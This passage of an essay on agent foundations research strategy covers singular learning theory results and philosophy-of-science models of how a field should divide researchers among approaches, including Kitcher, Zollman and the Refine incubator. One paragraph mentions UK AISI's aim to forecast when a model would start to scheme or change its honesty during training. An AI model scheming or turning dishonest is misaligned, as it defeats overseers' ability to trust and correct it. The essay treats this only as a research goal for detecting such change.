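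A Bayesian learner with *n* data points favors the solution with the lowest total, which is roughly *n* times its average loss plus λ log *n*, where the coefficient λ measures the solution's complexity. Suppose a complicated solution has an average loss 0.01 lower than a simpler one's and a coefficient 10 higher. With 1,000 data points, the lower loss reduces its total by 10 but the higher coefficient adds 69, so the learner prefers the simpler solution. With 10,000, the reduction is 100 and the addition is 92, so it prefers the complicated one. The learner can therefore switch suddenly from one kind of solution to another as the data grow. *Patterning* (2026) explains that if two solutions have the same loss, the learner prefers the one with the lower coefficient.

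But developers train networks with gradient descent rather than Bayesian inference. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it "a central open question" whether the theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

Nobody can directly measure a volume in millions of dimensions, so researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the usual formula:

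estimated λ = *nβ* × (average loss nearby − loss at the trained setting)

To get the average, a program starts at the trained setting and takes many small random steps. The steps tend towards lower loss, and a further term pulls them back towards the start. *β* controls how strongly the loss restrains the steps. If nearby settings are almost as good as the trained one, the average loss hardly rises and the estimate is low. In the example with two parameters, each parameter that affects the loss adds about one half to the estimate and any other adds nothing, which agrees with the volumes.

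Estimates are harder to trust for real networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) points out that without a known value for comparison, it can be hard to tell whether the sampling has run long enough, and choosing good settings for it can take a lot of computation. Mathematicians have worked out exact values for some families of models, but those models are far simpler than a modern language model.

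### What singular learning theory has found in networks

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) reports one of the larger results. It uses a related measure called susceptibility, which is how part of a network would respond to a small change in its training data. The experiment calculated a set of susceptibilities for each of 780,000 tokens in context, using Pythia-14M, a language model with only 14 million parameters. Tokens with similar susceptibilities formed clusters, including the starts and ends of sentences, mathematics and code-like syntax. The paper concludes that the model had learned to respond to hundreds of patterns, and that this structure persists in models of other sizes.

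This shows in detail what a network has learned from its data. The method would matter more for alignment if it could find unexpected patterns, since a reader could have guessed that a language model distinguishes the start of a sentence from the end. Pythia-14M is also more than 600 times smaller than the largest model Balcells and colleagues used. A pattern such as "this sentence is ending" isn't about the model itself, the truth of an unproved theorem or the choice of a successor.

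*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to a more agent-like system, one that learned by acting in a gridworld, a simple environment made of squares. The paper replaced ordinary loss with regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one, and proved that the local learning coefficient governs which policies a Bayesian-style learner will favour. The theory predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complicated ones with low regret. In the gridworld, regret did fall in sharp steps while the coefficient rose.

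If this holds for larger systems, a rising coefficient might reveal a change in how an AI makes decisions. But the experiment keeps the usual separation between agent and environment. The agent doesn't have to predict its own choices, and nothing in the gridworld can modify it.

### How the work is supposed to help

Most of these researchers don't claim to be solving MIRI's problems. Shai and colleagues argued in 2024 that it is hard to interpret or trust language models without knowing what computations they learn in training. Ehrlich and colleagues hope to divide a large model into parts that people could inspect and steer one at a time. Timaeus wants to explain how training data produce a model's behaviour, and planned in 2025 to focus on techniques for present and near-future models.

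UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a page of its research agenda, makes a similar case for studying the training process and not just the finished model. If developers could forecast when a model would start to scheme, they could intervene before it did harm. UK AISI asks whether local learning coefficients can predict sudden changes in a model's honesty, and whether susceptibilities can help identify which change in training data would produce a particular change in behaviour. The experiments described here don't answer these questions, which remain for future research.

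Jesse Hoogland, who announced the organisation now called Resolution, expects AI to do much more of the research. He thinks a principled theory would also help people choose which automated projects to pursue, since "a proof is worth a thousand experiments".

A critic could accept all of this and still say that the hard part has been left out. The ideal observer in computational mechanics knows the process exactly, stands outside it, and can do any calculation the update requires. None of this is true of Emmy. A successful prediction of a fractal confirms a good account of how Alexei should update his beliefs from what he sees on his screen. Singular learning theory may explain why training produced one system and not another, but not what would make either system trustworthy.

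Defenders can reasonably answer the criticism, at least on reflective stability, because a designer that could read a successor's beliefs and goals would not have to rely only on general arguments for trusting it. Singular learning theory could also help with subsystem alignment, because training is a search that might produce a smaller searcher. But experimenters have so far read beliefs about letters and simple automata, not goals. UK AISI says it knows of no earlier work on whether training passes through phases with different internal goals.

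The experiments are some evidence of dilution, since they do resemble the work that keeps Wentworth's Bob in the field. A newcomer can train a small network and compare it with an exact prediction. A lead researcher on the study of six language models did the work as part of MATS, and Levinson had a scholarship from Simplex.

The two kinds of work also share a funder, as Balcells and colleagues acknowledge support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supported AFFINE. The two projects could therefore have competed for its money, but this doesn't show that either would have received more if the other had not applied.

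### Experiments that would give a foothold

These methods could be applied to the core problems. The most direct change would be to put the network inside the loop that Ehrlich and colleagues studied, so that its outputs affect the other agent and return as new observations. Researchers could then look for a belief about the network itself and alter it, as they already do with beliefs about outside agents. Meulemans and colleagues' theory gives a testable prediction, a three-quarters threshold for cooperating in their prisoner's dilemma. If researchers altered the network's estimate that the other agent would match its move, and its choice changed at about that threshold, the experiment would be a starting point for work on world-models and decision theory.

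*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes a more thoroughly embedded setting. The agent is a program running inside a simulated environment, and the environment's rules carry out the agent's computations. The agent's capacity is limited by the number of internal states it can have. A network in such a world would literally face Emmy's difficulty.

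Logical uncertainty would need a different experiment. Suppose researchers trained a network to judge whether a program will output 1, but gave it far too little time to run the program. The ideal observer of computational mechanics already knows the answer, so it always assigns a probability of 0 or 1. A real network's probabilities would have to fall somewhere in between. A theory that predicted those probabilities before training, as Shai and colleagues predicted the fractal, would be a first step on logical uncertainty. Piotrowski and colleagues' work on restricted updating may be the best starting point, because it already derives a network's beliefs from a limit on its computation.

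An experiment on reflective stability would need a trained agent to choose which of several networks should replace it, without being able to simulate what they would do. Observing the choice alone would teach researchers little. They would need to use a theory to specify in advance what evidence about a successor is sufficient, and then check whether successors chosen on that evidence kept the original goal.

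None of these was tried in the experiments described here. The closest proposal in UK AISI's agenda concerns agents that can run computations internally, as language models do when they execute code or call other models. The question is whether such an agent could learn what an unknown program does from a few queries, with a proven limit on its errors. UK AISI says it is not aware of any prior work on this question either.

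## What models of divided research effort imply

Supporters of breadth reason like venture capitalists, who expect most of their investments to fail and hope that one will cover the losses. Since 1990, philosophers of science have used mathematical models to study how a community should divide its researchers among approaches that may not work. These models show which facts the argument for breadth depends on, but they can't estimate how likely anyone is to make initial progress on the core problems.

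### Why a community should hedge

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) tells a fable about chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. A chemist who uses X-ray crystallography has a better chance of finding it than one who guesses and builds models. The chemists are all rational, so they all use crystallography, and they "are still working on the problem". Each chose sensibly, but as a group they relied entirely on a method that didn't work.

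In Kitcher's simplest model, *n* people using a method find the answer with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)). Here *p* is the method's ceiling, the best chance it could offer with unlimited people, and *k* measures how quickly it responds to extra ones. The first few people raise the chance a lot and later ones hardly at all. Suppose *N* people choose between two methods that respond equally quickly and never both succeed. The best number for the more promising method is then

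*N*/2 + ln(*p*₁/*p*₂)/(2*k*)

and the community should divide whenever this is less than *N*.

For example, suppose the ceilings are 60% and 30%, *k* is 0.1 and there are 40 people. If they all use the better method, their chance of success is 59%. Under the formula, the best split is about 23 people on the better method and 17 on the other, which raises the chance to 79%. Those 17 people add nearly 25 percentage points by using the worse method, compared with five if they had joined the other 23.

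Dividing the work still requires somebody to choose the worse method. Kitcher imagines scientists who care only about winning a prize, and assumes that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. The more people use a method, the smaller each person's chance of winning if it succeeds. In the example, people stop switching once 30 are using the better method and 10 the other, which gives the community a 76% chance of success. Competing for the prize gets them most of the way to the best division, even though none of them is trying to help the community.

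Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, makes a similar case for the custom of crediting only the first person to make a discovery. He argues that this custom distributes researchers efficiently when a second success would add little to the first. That condition holds for a race to find one molecule, but less so for the core problems. Logical induction was a success on logical uncertainty, but it did not reduce the need for a success on reflective stability.

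Both arguments assume that each scientist knows how many people are working on every project and how much one more would help, as Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) point out in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*. They simulated 500 scientists scattered over a grid of 35 by 35 units, where distance represented difficulty of communication. The scientists chose between two projects with the same ceiling, one of which needed more people to reach it. When everyone could see everyone else, most of them correctly chose the harder project. When they could see only 12 units or less, most chose the easier one, because they couldn't see how many others were already working on it and thought it still needed help. Below 7 units, nobody worked on the harder one.

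People also drift towards easier problems in Wentworth's selection model, but in these simulations they don't have to get stuck or lose funding first. The direction of the error depends on the size of the community. In another version, Muldoon and Weisberg let the scientists disagree about how easy the projects were. A community of 500 put too many people on the easier project, but a community of 50 put too few on it and misplaced about 17% of its scientists. Agent foundations is closer in size to the smaller community, and many of its researchers meet each other every year. These simulations therefore give little reason to expect that ignorance alone would leave the core problems without researchers.

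### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose a field has 40 researchers. If *n* of them work directly on the core problems, their chance of getting a foothold is 0.10(1 − e^(−*n*/10)). If all 40 do, the chance is about 9.8%.

Now suppose 20 researchers stay on the core and the rest form four groups of five, each with a different outside approach. The chance for the core falls to 8.6%. Each outside group has a 0.04(1 − e^(−5/5)), or about 2.5%, chance of succeeding by its own standards. Unlike in Kitcher's model, several groups can succeed, and their chances are independent. If every outside success also gives a foothold on the core problems, the chance of at least one foothold is about 17.5%. If none does, the chance is 8.6%.

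The outcome therefore depends on *q*, the chance that an outside success bears on the core. The chance of at least one foothold is

1 − (1 − 0.0865)(1 − 0.0253*q*)⁴

which reaches 9.8% when *q* is about 0.13. Breadth wins if more than roughly one in eight outside successes bears on the core problems.

That standard is low because the second 20 people on the core add only 1.2 percentage points. The example assumes this small gain by dividing *n* by 10, so the first ten people get 63% of the way to the 10% ceiling. The table changes only that divisor.

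| People needed to get 63% of the way to the ceiling | Chance with 40 on the core | Chance with 20 on the core | Share of outside successes that must bear on the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.0% | 9.8% | 2% |
| 10 | 9.8% | 8.6% | 13% |
| 20 | 8.6% | 6.3% | 25% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, so a supporter and a critic could both accept the model and still disagree completely.

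The result depends even more on the shape of the curve. Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until they have a critical mass of people. Suppose the core problems require such a method, and it needs all 40 researchers to reach the 10% ceiling. On his S-shaped curve, 20 researchers would have a 5% chance of success, and 53% of outside successes would have to bear on the core to make up for the loss. But the outside groups might need a critical mass too, in which case five people could achieve almost nothing.

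Kitcher notes that under these conditions, one person who leaves a popular method can't contribute enough to another method to make the move worthwhile. He suggests that it helps if the head of a laboratory can move a whole group at once. Resolution did something similar when it hired five people for its agent foundations team, though they were returning to an old approach.

The example also assumes that researchers on the core get in each other's way, or at least repeat each other's work. Much of the work since 2018 doesn't fit that assumption, because researchers such as Garrabrant and Demski mostly pursued separate questions. If 40 core researchers each pursued a separate idea with a small chance of success, and their combined chance was still 9.8%, losing half of them would reduce it to 5.0%. About half of the outside successes would then have to bear on the core to make up for the loss.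 Soares hopes for a field like this, with a hundred fairly uncorrelated agendas on the hard problem. Researchers there would have much less reason to leave the core for the sake of variety, because the core would already be varied.

### When the outsiders are newcomers

The comparison so far assumes that all 40 people would work on the core problems in a narrow field. Suppose instead that the 20 outsiders are physicists and statisticians who would never have worked on those problems. The narrow field then has only its 20 core researchers and an 8.6% chance of success. Adding the outsiders takes no one away from the core problems, so it can't lower that chance, which stays at 8.6% if none of the outsiders' successes are relevant and rises to 17.5% if all of them are.

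Mixed cases fall in between. If five of the 20 outsiders would otherwise have joined the core, the narrow field would have a 9.2% chance, and the broad field would do better if about 6% of outside successes were relevant. Dilution by itself does no harm in this model. The core's share of the field falls from 100% to 50% whether the outsiders are newcomers or converts, but the core problems receive less work only if some of the outsiders are converts.

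Kitcher acknowledges that his assumption of a fixed number of scientists is unreasonable, because people also move between fields. He adds that the difficulty of retraining may hinder such moves. A specialist in computational mechanics, for example, can't simply take a vacant place in decision theory. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions, as well as individual choices, affect how a community divides its work. In agent foundations, these institutions include funders, whose grants newcomers and core researchers may compete for. The argument about newcomers therefore depends on their bringing their own money and mentors, or attracting more of both.

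### Variety that lasts long enough

Other models are about when a community should stop exploring. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman 2009) starts from the history of peptic ulcers. Doctors gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and decades passed before others took it up again and showed that it was right.

In the models behind this work, each scientist repeatedly tries whichever of several treatments currently looks best and shares the results with colleagues. A run of bad luck can make the best treatment look worse than the others. If everyone sees those results, everyone may abandon it, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. In an earlier simulation, Zollman (2007) found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about each other's results, although it then takes longer to reach the right answer.

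*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) found that this benefit of poor communication disappears when some of the model's settings change. The benefit of temporary variety appears in a wider range of models. Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, a page of definitions, quotes Zollman as saying that variety should last long enough that people don't drop theories too quickly, but not so long that they never settle on one. Either restricting information or starting people off with extreme opinions can preserve variety, but doing both makes it last too long.

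These models support keeping people on the core problems at least as much as they support adding others. The abandoned treatment in Zollman's model could stand for tiling agents, which lost MIRI's support in 2024, as easily as for a theory from biology. Kitcher similarly thinks geology was better off because a few people, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift when the evidence seemed to be against it. A supporter of breadth who relies on these arguments should therefore want a funded group working on logical uncertainty and reflective stability, even if most of the field considers those problems a poor bet.

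### Followers and mavericks

Weisberg and Muldoon, the two philosophers who criticised Kitcher and Strevens, also built the simulation that seems to favour newcomers most directly. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009) represents a research topic as a hilly landscape. Each point is an approach to the topic, and its height is the significance of what a researcher would find there. The simulated scientists include followers, who prefer approaches that others have already explored, and mavericks, who avoid them.

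In Weisberg and Muldoon's simulation, groups of only followers did worse than scientists who ignored each other, and groups of only mavericks did far better than either. Adding mavericks to a group of followers made the followers more productive, and Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that a mixture is ideal in many fields. But if groups of only mavericks do best, the simulation is better evidence for being a maverick than for dividing the work between two kinds of scientist.

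Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson made a more damaging criticism in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* (2015). They argued that deliberately looking for new approaches need not be the best strategy, and that most of the apparent benefit of variety came from errors in how the simulation implemented two of its three strategies. They also tried more rugged landscapes, where scientists can't make out the overall shape, and found that learning from others and dividing the work help only in particular circumstances. They didn't deny that dividing scientific work has real benefits, but they argued that this model hadn't explained them.

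Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, in *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded*, reproduced the original results in another programming language, but also found that small changes in the rules the scientists follow can make an important difference. Together, these criticisms leave little reason to use the simulation as evidence about any real field.

Even a perfect version of the landscape model would assume that all the research is relevant. Every hill in the landscape belongs to the topic, so a maverick who climbs one always adds something the community wants. Critics of broad agent foundations think many newcomers are working on a different topic, and the model can't test that claim.

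### When success is hard to recognise

Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise whether a method's answer is correct. In agent foundations, a mathematician can check a proof, but there is no comparable way to check whether the theorem helps anyone make progress on alignment. Researchers still disagree about how much logical induction matters for alignment, ten years after its publication.

This especially weakens the case for long shots. In the invented example, suppose that 10% of failed efforts look like successes. With all 40 researchers on the core, about half of the apparent successes would be false. For an outside group with a 2.5% chance of real success, about four in five would be false. Adding more such groups makes a real success more likely but also gives the field more false ones to sort through. Gietelink Oldenziel's warning about false prophets is therefore a bigger problem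 for his strategy than it first seems. Unlike a venture capitalist, who eventually finds out which companies made money, the field may not find out which successes were real.

The argument that credit guides researchers well has the same weakness. In *Novelty vs. Replicability*, Romero (2017) argues that rewarding the first discoverer makes sense only if the discovery is sound. One project repeated published psychology experiments and got the same result in about 39% of cases. The company Amgen tried to reproduce 53 landmark studies in early cancer research and succeeded with 11%. Other scientists had cited the studies that failed about as often as those that held up, so in Romero's words winners "take all but may not contribute all". Proof is a better safeguard for mathematical work, but it is imperfect, since the 2016 solution to the grain of truth problem had gaps.

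Kitcher has a second model, for choosing between rival theories, that makes the effect of weak tests easier to see. Two theories have probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂ of being true, which add up to one. If everyone works on the true theory, the community gains *u*₁, and if everyone works on the false one, it loses the same amount. If the community divides, it gains a smaller amount, *u*₂, but only if the true theory overcomes its current problems, which it does with probability *p* when enough people work on it. Dividing is better when

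*p* × *u*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂) × *u*₁

Suppose *u*₂ is half of *u*₁. If a true theory has a 50% chance of overcoming its problems, the community should divide its researchers between the two theories unless the favourite is more than 62.5% likely to be true, in which case everyone should work on the favourite. If a true theory has only a 10% chance, that threshold falls to 52.5%. The less likely a true theory is to overcome its problems, the less the community gains by testing both.

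This bears on the disagreement about whether a theory of agency should start from expected utility maximisation. Supporters of breadth often say that nobody knows which framework is right, which is a good reason to divide effort among several. But they also say that the field has few ways to test a framework, which in Kitcher's model is a reason not to divide it. Kitcher also makes what he calls the very optimistic assumption that a false theory never overcomes all its problems. Without experiments to contradict it, a false theory of agency might survive for a long time.

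Muldoon and Weisberg argue that a project's true chance of success is either zero or one. Chemists working with phlogiston, a substance that supposedly escaped when things burned, could never have found the real principles of chemical reactions, however many of them tried. The probabilities between zero and one in these models are bets that people would be willing to make. The same applies to estimates of the share of outside successes that bear on the core problems. There are so few successes to count that anyone estimating this share has to judge particular results, for example by asking which assumptions they remove.

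### The Refine incubator

The models assume that a community can have different approaches if it wants them. In 2022 Adam Shimi, a researcher at the London AI company Conjecture, tried to produce some through a programme called Refine. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), which explains his reasoning, argues that no existing approach to alignment seemed sufficient and that many important discoveries had come from combining evidence from different approaches. It adds that newcomers rarely tried anything very different because they mostly learned from established researchers and picked up their ways of seeing the problem.

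Refine paid five people to spend three months developing their own ideas. The money came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's future. Participants spent the first two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and how alignment researchers reason. They spent the next ten weeks proposing ideas, discussing them and writing them up. Shimi acted as a generalist mentor, so that participants would not simply adopt a specialist's agenda. One of the five was Gietelink Oldenziel, who argued for a broad range of research bets in the 2023 dialogue.

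The Refine programme aimed to create researchers with radically different agendas of their own. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) reports that none of the five participants met that standard. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still working out an agenda, one had found a neglected opportunity to help build the field, and one felt they needed more training first. Together they had published about 25 posts, and all said they would highly recommend the programme.

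Shimi blamed the design more than the idea. He had advertised mainly on effective altruism and rationalist websites and chat groups, so the applicants were alike in many ways, and there was "no way" he would end up with a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected more strictly for people ready to do independent research, and taught them more about the alignment problem at the start.

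Five people over three months is a very small trial. If each participant had a one in four chance of producing a radically new agenda, all five would fail about a quarter of the time. Shimi also made his assessment within weeks of the programme's end, which is early to judge a research agenda. Refine could not have shown whether variety helps to solve alignment, because it didn't produce the variety it was meant to test.

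Its failure is still relevant to the invented example, which assumed that the four outside groups succeed or fail independently. If they instead share a hidden assumption that makes them all succeed or all fail together, the chance of any outside success falls from 9.7% to 2.5%. If their results are also either all relevant or all irrelevant to the core, the share that must bear on it rises from 13% to about 51%. Four approaches with different names may be little better than one if the people behind them learned to see the problem in the same way. Recruiting established scientists from other fields, as ILIAD does, should help more than training newcomers who read the same websites.

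Shimi had also come to doubt the goal of creating new researchers and new directions. He thought it sidelined the hardest part of alignment, working out concretely what needs doing, and left it to the next generation. He wrote that this might be the right choice if there were plenty of time, but he had his own ideas about how to tackle the hard part, and he went back to working on them.
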